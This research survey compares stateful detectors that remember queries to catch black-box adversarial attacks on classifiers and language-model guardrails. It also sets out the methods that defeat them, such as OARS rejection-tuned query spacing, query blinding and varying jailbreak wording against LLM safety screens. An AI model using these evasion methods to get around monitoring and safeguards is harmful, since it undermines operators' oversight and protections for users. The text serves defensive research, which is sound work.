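Li and colleagues tested Blacklight against five attacks on classifiers for handwritten digits, traffic signs, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. Blacklight detected every attack before it succeeded. For four of the five, it flagged at least 95% of the queries and raised the first flag within seven queries on average. The Boundary Attack was harder to detect. Blacklight flagged 62% to 95% of its queries and took 19 to 48 queries to detect it.

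The researchers considered three responses to a flagged query. Banning the account would punish customers whose queries the defense flagged by mistake, and attackers could continue from another account. Misleading answers would be complicated to design and might occasionally be correct. They chose to reject the query and leave the account open, which works only if the defense catches most of the attacker's queries. With this response, no attack succeeded within 100,000 queries.

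Some of those attacks would have failed anyway. Without rejection, four of the five attacks on handwritten digits succeeded less than half the time within 100,000 queries. The CIFAR-10 results are more informative because the typical attack there needed only 760 to 6,447 queries.

The results also depend on what the attacker does after a rejection. Li and colleagues describe their attackers as persistent, but Feng and colleagues say that each attack in that evaluation ended at its first match. The zero success rate is weak evidence about attackers who choose a different picture after a rejection, and later adaptive attacks did much better.

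Li and colleagues simulated attacks that need fewer queries by keeping only an evenly spaced sample of each attack's queries, then tested whether Blacklight still detected them. It detected at least 89% of each kind of attack with 50 queries left, and between 31% and 100%, depending on the attack, with ten left. Attacks were also harder to detect when the researchers allowed changes to the image four times as large, with the detection rate for two of them falling to 40%.

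Blacklight's false positive rate was below 0.1% on the test pictures. Requiring only 15 matching hashes instead of 25 raised it to 0.74% on CIFAR-10. Feng and colleagues later measured a rate of 0.2% at the default setting on about a million small pictures, and 0.9% with a looser threshold. The difference may partly reflect the number of pictures, since each stored picture is another chance for an accidental match. A service-wide history therefore probably causes more false positives as it fills up.

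### Blacklight's criticism of the earlier detector

Li and colleagues also ran their five attacks against the 2019 detector. This time they assumed that the attacker simply carried on after each flag, from another account if necessary. The results are for CIFAR-10:

| Attack | Queries flagged, 2019 detector | Queries flagged, Blacklight | Attack success, 2019 detector | Attack success, Blacklight |
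|---|---|---|---|---|
| NES with scores | 1.8% | 98.4% | 97% | 0% |
| NES with labels | 1.3% | 98.4% | 85% | 0% |
| Boundary Attack | 1.0% | 68.8% | 82% | 0% |
| ECO | 1.8% | 99.6% | 78% | 0% |
| HopSkipJump | 1.7% | 96.4% | 100% | 0% |

A detector that clears its query history after each flag, and then needs 50 more queries before it can flag again, can flag at most about 2% of an attack's queries. Rejecting the flagged queries therefore hardly slows the attacker.

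This criticism is fair if accounts are easy to get, but the reset made sense under the original assumptions. Chen and colleagues expected each flag to end an account, so they cleared the history in the experiment to imitate an attacker starting again with a new account. Li and colleagues attribute the reset to the computation needed to compare codes, and their timings show that a long history would have slowed the detector. They didn't report how many attack queries the 2019 detector would flag with a continuous, service-wide history, so we can't tell from this comparison how much of Blacklight's advantage comes from its fingerprints and how much from keeping the history.

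### Perceptual hashes and better encoders

Blacklight's hashes change completely when a segment changes at all. PIHA, a defense from 2023, instead uses a perceptual hash, which is meant to change only a little when a picture looks a little different. To compute it, PIHA blurs the picture slightly, keeps only the hue of each pixel, adds up the values in blocks of 7 × 7 pixels, and records the local pattern of the resulting blocks. It keeps a service-wide history and, like Blacklight, rejects any query that is too close to a stored one.

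The evidence is mixed on whether PIHA or Blacklight is better. Hooda and colleagues added random noise to pictures and found that PIHA recognized more of the noisy copies than Blacklight at the same false positive rate. But when Feng and colleagues ran complete, undisguised attacks, Blacklight stopped all of them, while the Square attack succeeded against PIHA on 23% to 29% of pictures, usually after about three queries. The second test used each defense's default threshold, which could explain some of the difference. Feng and colleagues also replaced Blacklight's fingerprints with two established perceptual hashes, PHash and Facebook's PDQ, and an adaptive attack still succeeded at least 96% of the time.

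Hooda and colleagues also tried to prove how tight the trade-off between detection and false positives is. Let α be the chance that two unrelated pictures match, M the average distance between unrelated pictures, and δ the noise an attacker adds. Let K_L and K_U be the smallest and largest factors by which the feature extractor can stretch a distance. Then

detection rate ≤ P(‖δ‖ ≤ (K_U/K_L) · M/(1 − α)).

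A higher α raises the limit on detection. But K_U/K_L and 1/(1 − α) are never less than 1, so the limit is close to 100% unless the attacker's copies are about as far apart as unrelated pictures. The copies in real attacks are much closer together, so the theorem barely limits their detection. The experiments are better evidence of a trade-off between detection and false positives. On collections of up to a million pictures, catching more noisy copies always meant more false positives for both Blacklight and PIHA, and larger noise made the trade-off worse.

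More recently, *AdvQDet* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) returned to trained encoders. It adapts the image encoder from CLIP, a large model that connects pictures with captions, by training it on pairs of altered pictures, including adversarial ones, so that variants of the same picture have similar encodings. Across seven attacks and five image collections, it detected an average of 97% of attacks within three queries and 99% within five. These query limits make the test harder than Blacklight's main one, which counted a detection at any point before the attack succeeded.

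Wang and colleagues also suggest responding to a match more gently, by returning the answer the service gave for the earlier picture. The attacker then learns nothing new, and an honest customer still gets a usable label.

### The privacy cost of a shared history

A service-wide history can reveal what other customers have sent. A user can find out whether somebody has uploaded a particular picture to a service that uses Blacklight by uploading the same picture and seeing whether the service rejects it. *Privacy Side Channels in Machine Learning Systems* (2023) tested this on 2,000 CIFAR-10 pictures, half of which were treated as already sent by other users. The method correctly determined whether each picture had been sent before.

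This behavior would also inconvenience honest customers, because Blacklight rejects the second copy if two people send the same popular photograph on the same day. Test collections of distinct pictures contain few such repeats, so they would understate how often this happens. Returning the earlier answer would help the second customer but might not fully protect the first customer's privacy. If the service also returns scores, a snoop could send a slightly altered copy of a picture and check for signs that the scores belong to another image.

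Keeping a separate history for each account avoids this leak, but it lets attackers start again with every new account.

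## Can attackers make related queries look unrelated?

Attackers can hide the relation between queries from Blacklight and PIHA, mainly because both defenses reject queries openly, and attackers can use the rejections to learn how far apart their next queries must be. Detectors published since 2024 have done much better, though mostly in tests run by their own designers.

### Query blinding

Chen and colleagues tried to evade their own 2019 detector by disguising each query, a technique they called query blinding. An attacker who wants the label of a picture x sends an altered picture b(x) instead and works out the label of x from the answer. For example, the attacker can brighten a CIFAR-10 picture by adding 0.05 to every value, on a scale from 0 to 1, which moves it 0.05 × √3,072 ≈ 2.8 units away from the original. The content is still recognizable and the classifier will probably return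 the same label, so the attacker can use the answer directly.

The researchers tried eight alterations, including rotation, cropping, contrast changes and random noise. These tests favored the detector because its encoder had been trained on the same kinds of alteration. The researchers also trained an autoencoder (a network that reconstructs its input) to disguise pictures, keeping the label the same while making two disguised versions of one picture as different as possible.

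The last column of this table compares the detections with the most that the detector could have made, given that it can flag at most one query in 51:

| Attack and disguise | Success rate | Queries | Detections | Share of possible detections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NES, mild brightness change | 55% | 13,500 | 264 | about 100% |
| NES, strong brightness change | 43% | 24,500 | 481 | about 100% |
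| NES, autoencoder | 76% | 13,400 | 97 | 37% |
| Boundary Attack, brightness change | 2% | 24,100 | 473 | about 100% |
| Boundary Attack, autoencoder | 61% | 34,200 | 240 | 36% |

The brightness change hid nothing, since the detector still flagged the attack as often as it could. Detections fell from 6,377 for undisguised NES to 264 because the researchers had also changed NES to send far fewer queries. Only the autoencoder made many queries look unrelated. The detector's encoder was still useful against it, because a simpler detector that compared pixels caught the same attack only 12 times.

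Disguising queries can also make the attack fail. The Boundary Attack sets its step size based on the labels it gets back, and the brightness changes made those labels misleading. Its steps shrank too quickly, so it stopped making progress before reaching the target picture.

Chen and colleagues also tried sending only widely spaced pictures, training a small local copy of the classifier on the answers, and building the adversarial example on that copy. The attack worked on 14% of pictures and triggered 82 detections.

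They judged their detector safe because even the stealthiest of these attacks would use up dozens of accounts. They also thought an attacker couldn't learn much about the secret encoder. A ban reveals that some picture was close to earlier ones, but they calculated that an attacker could extract at most about 5.6 bits of information per account this way, using around 68 queries each time. Imitating an encoder usually takes tens of thousands of examples or more, so they expected the attacker to need thousands of accounts.

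That calculation is reasonable for an attacker who wants to imitate the encoder, but it doesn't cover one who only wants to know how far apart to space the queries.

### Learning from rejections

The spacing between queries is a single number, and Feng and colleagues showed in 2023 that an attacker can tune it by trial and error. The defense rejects a query that is too close to an earlier one, so the attacker widens the spacing when too many queries are rejected and narrows it when few are. This quickly leads to the smallest spacing that usually avoids a match. The attacker then continues at that spacing and replaces any rejected query with a new random one. The method, called Oracle-guided Adaptive Rejection Sampling (OARS), doesn't require the attacker to know which defense is in use.

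They added this method to six existing attacks and ran them against Blacklight on 1,000 CIFAR-10 pictures:

| Attack | Output used | Success, original attack | Success, adapted attack | Average queries when successful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NES | Scores | 0% | 96% | 1,585 |
| Square | Scores | 0% | 93% | 206 |
| HopSkipJump | Labels | 0% | 86% | 1,573 |
| QEBA | Labels | 0% | 97% | 1,324 |
| SurFree | Labels | 0% | 83% | 149 |
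| Boundary | Labels | 0% | 99% | 2,819 |

The original attacks stopped at the first match, so part of the difference could come from persistence alone. In a smaller test on 100 pictures, the attacks replaced rejected queries without first learning the spacing. SurFree succeeded on 79% of pictures, but the other five succeeded on 7% at most, so most of the attacks needed to learn the spacing to succeed often.

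Query blinding did poorly in the same test. Randomly rotating, shifting and zooming each query gave Square a 33% success rate and the other attacks at most 1%. Square's successes took two queries on average, so they were mostly lucky early guesses.

The adapted attacks were less reliable on larger pictures. On 100 ImageNet pictures, their success rates ranged from 38% to 100% against Blacklight and from 46% to 100% against PIHA. The attacks also needed more queries than attacks on an undefended model, but the extra cost was small. For NES on CIFAR-10, the average rose from about 900 queries to 1,500, an increase that would cost less than a dollar at typical prices. The largest reported increase would cost about $18.

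Adjusting Blacklight didn't help much. Loosening its similarity threshold more than quadrupled false positives, but every adapted attack still succeeded more than 63% of the time because the attacks spaced their queries farther apart. Other bin widths and window lengths left every success rate at 80% or more. Running Blacklight and PIHA together lowered the rates to between 63% and 95%, but the combination would also flag more honest queries.

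The method may carry over to text. Blacklight completely stopped an attack that swaps words for synonyms to fool a classifier of film reviews. An adapted version of the attack succeeded on 78% of 100 reviews, but it changed a fifth of the words on average, which is a lot for an attack meant to preserve the reviews' meaning.

Since rejections reveal the spacing, a defender could hide them by returning random labels instead. Feng and colleagues didn't test this, but they expect that an attacker could recognize random answers from their distribution. The defense could also cause misclassifications itself, for example by randomly answering "cat" when someone sends the same dog photograph a second time.

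The outcome also depends on what counts as a win for the attacker. In *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses* (2024), the attacker must fool the classifier without ever triggering an alarm. Under that rule, simple detectors that remember only the last 50 queries were effective, even against Square. The rule makes sense for a service that bans people who can't easily return, but if a service only rejects queries, the attacker can keep trying for as long as they can pay for more.

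### Why the defender can't just loosen the threshold

A looser threshold catches more widely spaced variants but also brings more false positives. The limit on detection that Hooda and colleagues derived depends on K_L and K_U, the smallest and largest factors by which the feature extractor H stretches distances. Their proof has three steps:

1. A variant x + δ matches x if their codes are within the similarity threshold τ. Since H stretches the distance by at least K_L, a match is possible only if ‖δ‖ ≤ τ/K_L.
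2. Two unrelated pictures always match if the distance between them is at most τ/K_U. The false match rate α is therefore at least the share of unrelated pairs that are this close.
3. Let M be the average distance between unrelated pictures. By Markov's inequality, the share of pairs farther apart than τ/K_U is at most M · K_U/τ. This share is also at least 1 − α, so τ ≤ K_U · M/(1 − α).

The first and third steps together mean that a variant can match only if ‖δ‖ ≤ (K_U/K_L) · M/(1 − α), so the detection rate is at most the probability that ‖δ‖ is within this limit. The limit grows with the spread of ordinary pictures, the false match rate the defender accepts, and how unevenly the extractor stretches distances.

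An example shows how loose the bound is. Suppose unrelated CIFAR-10 pictures are 20 units apart on average, α is 0.1%, and K_U = K_L. Gaussian noise with standard deviation β on each of the 3,072 values has a length of about 55β. The bound stays near 100% until β reaches about 0.36 on a scale from 0 to 1, and noise that strong would ruin the picture. The theorem therefore can't explain why Blacklight failed against much smaller changes.

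The ratio K_U/K_L is the part that depends on the choice of extractor. A good extractor shrinks the differences between variants of one picture and preserves those between unrelated pictures, so its ratio has to be well above 1. Hooda and colleagues estimated how much each extractor stretches differences by adding noise to ImageNet pictures. The amount of stretching varied more for PIHA than for Blacklight, which fits with PIHA being better at detecting noisy copies.

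That fits the theory, but a high ratio allows good detection without guaranteeing it. A high ratio also means that some small changes to a picture move its code a long way, and an attacker can look for those changes. Neither defense strictly meets the theorem's assumptions, because their hashes can give two slightly different pictures the same code. This makes K_L zero, and the bound then rules out nothing.

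Wider spacing also makes the attacker's gradient estimates less accurate. When Hooda and colleagues estimated gradients from more widely scattered copies, following those gradients did less to fool the classifier. These measurements are better evidence than their proof, whose inequality is false for very small noise, where the estimate as they define it shrinks toward zero. Judging by the results against Blacklight, attacks can often succeed despite this loss of accuracy.

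### Judging a cluster of queries

*Query Provenance Analysis* keeps PIHA's method for comparing color pictures but bases its decisions on whole clusters of queries. It links each new query to the most similar earlier one, unless the two are no more alike than ordinary unrelated pictures. Attacks tend to produce clusters with a recognizable shape, in which many copies surround one picture and, after the attacker moves a step, many more surround the next.

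The system scores each cluster by adding up the similarities of its links. Suppose an adapted attack leaves 100 links with a similarity of 0.3 each, while an honest customer uploads two nearly identical photographs with a similarity of 0.9. The attack scores 30 and the customer 0.9, although the customer's average similarity is higher. A statistical test then flags clusters with unusually high scores, and a neural network trained on the shapes of attack clusters selects which of those to block. Without the network, the average false positive rate in one evaluation was 5.3%.

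The six adapted attacks succeeded 4% of the time on average across four image collections. In one run, every individual similarity stayed below the threshold for a match, but the system still detected the attack from the cluster's total score. The system wrongly flagged 0.23% of frames from videos of faces, compared with 32% for Blacklight and 24% for PIHA. These frames are a hard case because consecutive ones look alike.

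The system's main weakness is short attacks, because it only evaluates clusters of more than 15 queries. The Square attack succeeded on 20% of CIFAR-10 images, partly because it sometimes finishes within ten queries.

The system also clears its history every 24 hours. The researchers calculate that an attacker who stopped each day before detection would need 333 days to complete an average attack of 6,721 queries. But SurFree needs only 167 queries on CIFAR-10, which would take about eight days by the same calculation.

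The tests probably favor the defense in two ways. The neural network was trained on examples of all six attacks, so the results are weak evidence of how it would handle a new kind of attack. The adapted attacks were designed to avoid matches between pairs of queries, and the researchers ran them with their default settings. The study didn't test an attacker who knew about the clusters and might try to split an attack into many small clusters.

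### A more robust encoder

AdvQDet, by Wang and colleagues, still compares individual queries, but it uses an encoder trained to recognize altered and adversarial copies of the same picture. None of the six adapted attacks succeeded against it on CIFAR-10 or ImageNet, and it first detected them after about three queries on average.

Early detection alone wouldn't have been enough to stop the attack. In the same experiment, Blacklight first detected the adapted HopSkipJump attack on CIFAR-10 after about seven queries, yet the attack succeeded on every picture because it continued after the rejection. AdvQDet did better because its encoder apparently kept matching the later queries even after the attacker spaced them out.

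The researchers also tested attackers who know more about the defense. One had the public CLIP encoder that AdvQDet is built on, and another the fine-tuned encoder itself. Both alternated between attacking the classifier and altering the picture to mislead the encoder. AdvQDet still detected them within five queries, though full knowledge of the encoder lowered the similarity scores slightly. The fully informed attacker needed roughly 100 times as many queries to finish an attack, which suggests that the defense slows such an attacker down but may not stop them.

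When AdvQDet matches a query to an earlier one, it can repeat the earlier answer instead of rejecting the query. This also removes the visible rejections that the adapted attacks depend on, although an attacker who receives identical scores for two different pictures could still infer the match.

The main results are attack success, detection rates and the number of queries before detection. They don't include how many honest queries the defense matches by mistake, which matters because an honest customer might also upload several edited copies of one photograph.

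### Following the scores over time

Even a perfect measure of similarity can't distinguish an attack from a security camera that sends nearly identical pictures all day. *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks* (Lee, Fang and Chang, 2026) therefore also looks at how the classifier's scores change from one query to the next. An attacker chooses each step using earlier answers, so the score for the original label tends to drift. The researchers expect a camera's scores to vary without such a pattern. The defender can always check the scores for this drift, even if customers see only labels.

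Their system first groups similar queries. It compares parts of pictures in roughly the way Blacklight does, but it uses wider bins, rounds values partly at random, and picks at random which parts to compare. Once a group has at least 15 queries, the system takes the n scores for the label of the first picture and applies the Ljung–Box test:

Q = n(n + 2) · Σ ρₖ²/(n − k), summed over several gaps k,

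where ρₖ is the correlation between scores that are k queries apart. Q is large if earlier scores help to predict later ones. The system flags the group if a value of Q that large would occur by chance less than 2.5% of the time.

The random choices are partly a response to a weakness that Lee and colleagues found in Blacklight. An attacker can move a few well-chosen pixels into other bins, which changes the picture's code enough to break most of the matches while the picture looks almost the same. Used with the Boundary Attack, this method got past Blacklight without the long trial-and-error stage that OARS needs.

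In the clearest test, the researchers gave each system 100 attack sequences and 300 harmless ones from each image collection. The harmless sequences included noisy copies of one picture and consecutive camera stills:

| Defense | Attacks flagged, CIFAR-10 | Harmless sequences flagged, CIFAR-10 | Attacks flagged, ImageNet | Harmless sequences flagged, ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blacklight, default settings | 100 of 100 | 197 of 300 | 100 of 100 | 190 of 300 |
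| Blacklight, retuned | 53 of 100 | 0 of 300 | 41 of 100 | 0 of 300 |
| Lee and colleagues' system | 100 of 100 | 0 of 300 | 100 of 100 | 0 of 300 |

This is good evidence that the scores contain useful information beyond similarity, but a large service would probably see some false positives. A 2.5% cutoff should by itself flag about one patternless group in 40, and scores from a real camera may drift as the light changes or someone walks past.

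The evidence that the defense works against adaptive attackers is much weaker. Lee and colleagues tested OARS only against the first stage, which groups similar queries, using two attacks and 20 pictures from each collection. No attack succeeded within 50,000 queries, but zero successes on 20 pictures is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 14%. They did not test the second stage against an attacker who tries to hide the drift in the scores, for example by padding the attack with similar pictures whose answers don't matter.

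In the same experiment, the two attacks also never succeeded against Blacklight on CIFAR-10, where Feng and colleagues had reported success rates of 86% and 99% for them. Lee and colleagues used slow versions that needed between 20,000 and 35,000 queries even without a defense, so the query budget left little room for adapting. Since these versions also failed against Blacklight, their failure against the new system on CIFAR-10 is very weak evidence that it can resist such attacks.

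### How independent the tests are

A rerun by Wang and colleagues largely confirms that OARS defeats Blacklight, with success rates of 92% to 100% on CIFAR-10 and 37% to 93% on ImageNet. *Query Provenance Analysis* also reports success rates for OARS against Blacklight and PIHA, but on the three image collections it shares with the study by Feng and colleagues, all 36 rates are identical to that study's. Fresh runs would almost certainly differ somewhere, so the paper probably reused those figures rather than confirming them independently.

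The results above for the three newer detectors all come from their own designers. Blacklight also had a perfect record in its designers' tests, but a single new idea later defeated it. An outside researcher would need to attack the newer detectors' new features directly, including the clusters, the fine-tuned encoder and the drift in the scores. Wang and colleagues came closest to doing this when they gave the attacker their encoder.

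None of the classifiers in these experiments was randomized. The randomness in Lee and colleagues' system affects only which queries count as similar. The random rounding let some similar queries through at first, which led the OARS attack to use spacings 2% to 11% smaller than it did without the rounding. But no attack succeeded against either version, so the test can't show whether the randomness made the defense stronger.

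## Can query memory offset the weakness of randomness?

A query history can remove most of the advantage of repeating a query, as long as it detects the repeats and new accounts are hard to get. At best, it reduces an attacker's chance of success with a single account to that of one try. A service can get the same result by always giving the same answer to the same input, but attackers can respond by sending variants of that input.

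### Caps, bans and extra accounts

In this illustration with made-up numbers, an attacker keeps resending a harmful request to a randomized model that complies on 1% of tries, independently each time. If the service allows each account five tries, an attacker with one account has a 4.9% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.99⁵). With twenty accounts, the attacker gets 100 tries and about a 63% chance.

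Suppose the service instead sets no cap, but catches each failed try with probability d and bans the account. A try can then end in success (probability p), in a ban (probability (1 − p)d), or in neither, in which case the attacker tries again from the same position. Only the balance between success and a ban matters, so

P(success before a ban) = p/(p + (1 − p)d).

| Chance of catching a failed try (d) | One account succeeds | At least one of 20 accounts succeeds | Accounts needed on average |
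|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 17% | 97% | 6 |
| 20% | 4.8% | 63% | 21 |
| 50% | 2.0% | 33% | 50.5 |
| 100% | 1.0% | 18% | 100 |

A detector that catches one failed try in five protects about as well as a cap of five tries per account. Adding that cap to a weak detector (d = 5%) lowers an attacker's chance of success with one account from 17% to 4.4%, but adding it to a stronger detector (d = 50%) changes that chance very little.

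The formula never gives a value below p, because the first query has no earlier query to match. A model that always gives the same answer to the same request also fails on 1% of requests if its fixed answers were drawn at random, but resending doesn't help the attacker. Against someone who only resends, a history can therefore make a randomized model as safe as a fixed one, but not safer. Separate histories for each account provide less protection, since an attacker with twenty accounts still gets twenty first tries. A shared history that refuses every exact repeat would prevent this until the operator clears it.

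Account bans partly address the argument against randomness by Lucas and colleagues, who assumed that queries are cheap and risk-free for the attacker. Bans make queries risky, but how much that matters depends on the price of a new account.

### Where the model breaks down

The formula assumes that every try has the same chance of success, but some requests are much easier to break than others. An attacker who can pick targets with p = 2% succeeds 87% of the time in 100 tries, compared with 63% at p = 1%.

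The chance of getting caught also changes over time. Chen and colleagues' 2019 detector can't flag anything until it has 50 earlier queries to compare. At p = 1%, those 50 queries give the attacker a 39% chance of at least one success.

A more serious problem is that catches may not be independent. If one disguised variant gets past a detector, the next one with the same kind of disguise probably will too. Suppose half the attackers have a disguise that always works, and the detector always catches the other half after one failure. The average catch rate is still 50%, but attackers with unlimited tries now succeed about half the time rather than 2%. An average detection rate can therefore greatly overstate how well a defense works.

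Defenders can't simply raise d either, because of the trade-off with false positives that Hooda and colleagues measured.

*Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails* (2026) proves a limit on the risk from a language model that screens requests, but the limit applies to single queries and doesn't cover an attacker who sends many. For repeated queries, the paper measures how many of 30 malicious requests get at least one of their first N variants past the screen.

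### Does noise give the detector more to see?

Randomness and memory could in principle strengthen each other. An attacker who gradually changes a picture has to average out a randomized model's noise, which takes more queries and gives the detector more chances to catch the attack. The noise doesn't interfere with a detector that compares inputs, because the model adds the noise after receiving them.

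An experiment by Chen and colleagues shows part of this effect, although the noise came from the attacker rescaling pixel values to hide the relation between queries. When they rescaled the values more strongly, the average attack grew from 12,600 to 25,700 queries and detections rose from 246 to 504. They attribute this to less precise gradient estimates.

The effect could be large for short attacks. The SurFree attack needed 146 queries against the 2019 detector, so it could trigger at most two detections. If noise forced the attacker to repeat each query ten times, the attack could trigger up to 28.

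However, Qin and colleagues found that attackers can respond to noise by taking larger test steps. Larger steps also make the queries less similar, which is how attackers evade Blacklight. One change to the attack may therefore weaken both defenses, and their combined effect could be much smaller than expected from the query counts.

Noise could also hide the drift that an attack causes from a detector that tracks the model's scores over time, such as the one by Lee and colleagues. The operator could avoid this by running the detector on scores without the noise.

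The argument fails for an attacker who needs only one lucky answer, because this attacker has nothing to average. The randomness itself makes the attack possible. The Square attack on ordinary classifiers shows the advantage of finishing early.

Query memory therefore protects a language model well only if each try is already unlikely to succeed. If the service catches half of all failed tries (d = 50%), p has to be below about 2.6% to keep one account's chance of success before a ban under 5%. In Larsen's tests of small open models, the typical request that produced any full compliance took an expected two tries, which corresponds to p = 50%. With that p and the same d, an attacker succeeds before a ban 67% of the time.

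### Giving every repeat the same answer

A service can keep attackers from gaining new information by repeating a query if it stores each answer and returns it whenever the same input is submitted again. It can also derive the seed of its random-number generator from the input, for example by hashing the input with a secret key. The seed method needs no query history, but it works only if the rest of the computation is reproducible, which is hard to achieve for a language model on a busy server.

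Lucas and colleagues used one seed for all pictures in their fixed-noise tests. Deriving the seed from the input gives each picture its own noise, so an attacker can't learn a single noise pattern and then optimize every picture against it. But an invisible change to one pixel also produces new noise, and trying 100 such copies brings the attacker's chance of success back to about 63%. With a shared seed, such a change would usually leave the answer unchanged.

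Variants of a query also succeed more often than exact repeats against language models. Zhang and colleagues tested a classifier that screens requests before Llama 3.1 8B answers them. With 100 tries per target, the attack succeeded on 13 of 100 targets when the wording stayed the same and on 57 when the wording varied.

A service could try to give variants of a request the same seed by converting them to a standard form. Zhang and colleagues did this for letter case, spacing and character codes, but the conversion merged none of the random variants in their main comparison attack. A looser conversion would merge more of them, but it would also give the same seed to requests that mean different things.

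Their results suggest that fixing the safety decision and leaving the answer random is a more practical compromise. In one defense they tested, the model judges the request as part of generating its answer, so each new try also draws a new judgment. Turning off the model's randomness reduced the attack's success by a larger percentage with this defense than with no defense, and the difference was 29 to 82 percentage points. For a defense that used a separate judge at temperature zero, the difference was between −5 and 25 points.

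Zhang and colleagues therefore recommend a separate, deterministic check. They didn't measure its delay or cost, or how often it would refuse honest requests. The model can still produce a rare bad answer to any request that passes the check.

Fixed answers also make failures permanent. An input that gets a harmful answer once gets it every time, so an attacker can share the input with others. Including the account in the seed would keep the failure from carrying over to other accounts, but it would also give every new account a new random draw. The operator can, however, reproduce a permanent failure and block the input.

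### What happened in statistical databases

Database researchers faced this problem decades earlier. A statistical database answers questions such as "How many patients have this condition?" without revealing individual records. If it adds fresh noise to each answer, someone can repeat the question and average the answers.

*Secure Statistical Databases with Random Sample Queries* (Denning, 1980) proposed calculating each answer from a random sample of the matching records, with the sample determined by the query's wording. Repeating a query therefore gives the same answer. If each matching record has a 15/16 chance of being included, the typical error for a count of 667 people is about 1%. But an attacker can reword the query to get new samples and average the answers. Denning wanted to convert equivalent queries to a standard form first, but noted that this is computationally intractable.

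Dwork's *A Firm Foundation for Private Data Analysis* explains why storing answers doesn't solve the problem either. If the query language is rich enough, no algorithm can always decide whether two queries are equivalent. Checking each query against the history for dangerous combinations is also computationally infeasible, and refusing a query can itself reveal information.

Dwork also presents a theorem showing that attackers don't need repeats. Suppose each of n people has a secret value of 0 or 1, and the database answers questions about how many people in a chosen group have a 1, with an error of at most E. An attacker who asks about every possible group can recover all but 4E of the values:

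1. The attacker rules out every candidate database that differs from any answer by more than E. The true database always survives.
2. Take any surviving candidate and look at the people whose true value is 0. The candidate's count and the true count for this group are both within E of the answer, so they differ by at most 2E. Since the true count is zero, the candidate is wrong about at most 2E of these people.
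3. The same reasoning applies to the people whose true value is 1, so the candidate has at most 4E errors in total.

An attacker who asked about every possible group of 1,000 people, and got answers with an error of at most 2, would get at least 992 people's values right. Asking about every group is impossible in practice, but for n people, about n log² n questions about random groups are enough if the noise is much smaller than √n. A defense that recognized every repeated or reworded question would still miss this attack.

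Stored noise has worked better where the attacker can't choose the questions. *RAPPOR* (Erlingsson, Pihur and Korolova, 2014) describes a system that Google used in Chrome to collect statistics about settings. The paper illustrates the danger of fresh noise with a survey in which each person answers a yes-or-no question truthfully 75% of the time. If someone answers 100 times and says "yes" 75 times, the 50 extra "yes" answers make a true "yes" 3⁵⁰ times more likely than a true "no".

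RAPPOR prevents attackers from averaging out all the noise by creating one noisy version of each value on the user's device and using it for all later reports. It also adds fresh noise to each report, because an identical answer every time could be used to track the user. Averaging can remove only this fresh noise.

This protection weakens if the true value changes in a predictable way. Erlingsson and colleagues give the example of someone who reports their age in days. The value changes every day and gets new noise each time, and together the reports reveal the person's age. An attacker's variants of a query are related in the same way as these values.

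### The attack on Diffix

Diffix, a commercial database system, let analysts choose their questions and ask as many as they liked. Francis, Probst-Eide and colleagues (2018), in *Diffix-Birch*, call its method "sticky noise". Each condition in a query, such as "age = 37", adds two random numbers to the answer. The seed for one comes from the condition and a secret value, and the seed for the other also depends on which people the whole query matches. Each number has a standard deviation of 1, so the noise for a query with three conditions has a standard deviation of √6, or about 2.4 people.

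The designers knew that analysts could add conditions that don't affect the true answer, such as "age < 1000", and built defenses against this. Gadotti, Houssiau and colleagues (2018) still got past these defenses in *When the Signal is in the Noise*. They sent pairs of queries that match the same people unless the victim has a particular private attribute. Subtracting one answer from the other cancels much of the noise if the two groups are the same, but less if they differ by one person. Repeating the comparison with different irrelevant conditions shows whether the victim has the attribute.

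Gadotti and colleagues tested their attack on four datasets, using their own implementation of Diffix's counting queries. They correctly inferred the private attribute of 87% to 97% of people, with a median of 304 queries per person. A shorter version targeted only 55% of people but was right about 92% of them, using at most 32 queries each. A cap on queries would therefore have to be very low to stop the attack.

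Diffix's designers argued that real datasets rarely meet the assumptions of an earlier version of the attack. The later version checks whether its assumptions hold before guessing, which largely answers that objection.

Gadotti and colleagues recommend adding a query history even to a system with fixed noise, so that the operator can recognize the pattern of the attack and suspend the account. They expect a skilled attacker to try to evade it, as attackers can with other query histories, by varying the pattern and mixing in ordinary queries over a long period.

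The comparison with AI models is limited because every noisy database answer reveals a little about the secret, whereas most refusals from a language model reveal very little. But recognizing equivalent queries is probably harder for a language model service. Researchers couldn't reliably match equivalent database queries even though those queries have exact meanings, and people can phrase the same request in ordinary language in many different ways.

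### People who repeat queries for good reasons

Many honest users also send repeated queries. Someone may ask a chatbot for another version of a poem, software may resend a request after a connection fails, and thousands of people may ask the same question on the same day.

These repeats can outnumber attacks. Suppose a service has a million honest users and 100 attackers, and 1% of the honest users regenerate an answer at least five times in a day. A rule that flags five repeats would flag 10,000 honest users to catch at most 100 attackers. The operator could count only repeats of refused requests, since an attacker has little reason to continue after a success. That would spare the person with the poem, but not someone who keeps rephrasing a harmless medical question that the model wrongly refused.

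Evaluation scripts are harder to distinguish from attacks. Nguyen and colleagues ran Llama 2 themselves, but on a hosted service their 5,000 unchanged harmful requests would look just like an attack.

Stored answers would also have ruined their experiment. None of the requests succeeded on the first try, so a service that kept returning its first answer would have shown a success rate of zero after 100 tries. That rate would be accurate for unchanged repeats, but it would hide failures that an attacker could still find by trivially varying the request. An operator that reuses stored answers therefore needs to let testers get fresh ones.

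### Tests of both defenses together

Researchers have published almost no experiments that combine a randomized model with a query history. *MalProtect* (Rashid and Such, 2023), a study of malware detection, comes closest. It tested several stateful defenses on top of six kinds of classifier. Two of the six classifiers, Morphence and StratDef, are moving-target defenses, which switch between models so that an attacker can't study a fixed one.

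The attacker starts with a malicious program and changes its features until the classifier calls it harmless. MalProtect compares each query with the last 10,000 from all users. It looks for similar queries, an unusual number of features, features that many queries share, and programs unlike those in the training data. A small model combines these signals. When it detects an attack, the system answers "malware", so the attacker sees an ordinary failed attempt instead of a rejected query.

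Rashid and Such report that MalProtect reduced the attacks' success rate by more than 80% on Android and Windows programs, and that an attacker with full knowledge of the system still had little success. This shows that a query history can work alongside a changing model, but not that the two strengthen each other, because the moving-target defenses also differ from the other classifiers in how they are built and trained. The attacks changed the program step by step, so the study also provides little evidence about an attacker who resends the same file hoping for a different answer.

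Nobody appears to have published a direct test of whether query memory offsets the weakness of randomness in image classifiers or language models. Such a test would compare four versions of one model, with fresh or fixed noise and with or without a query history, against attackers who resend, vary or optimize their inputs. It would count the accounts each attacker loses and the honest users each defense flags.

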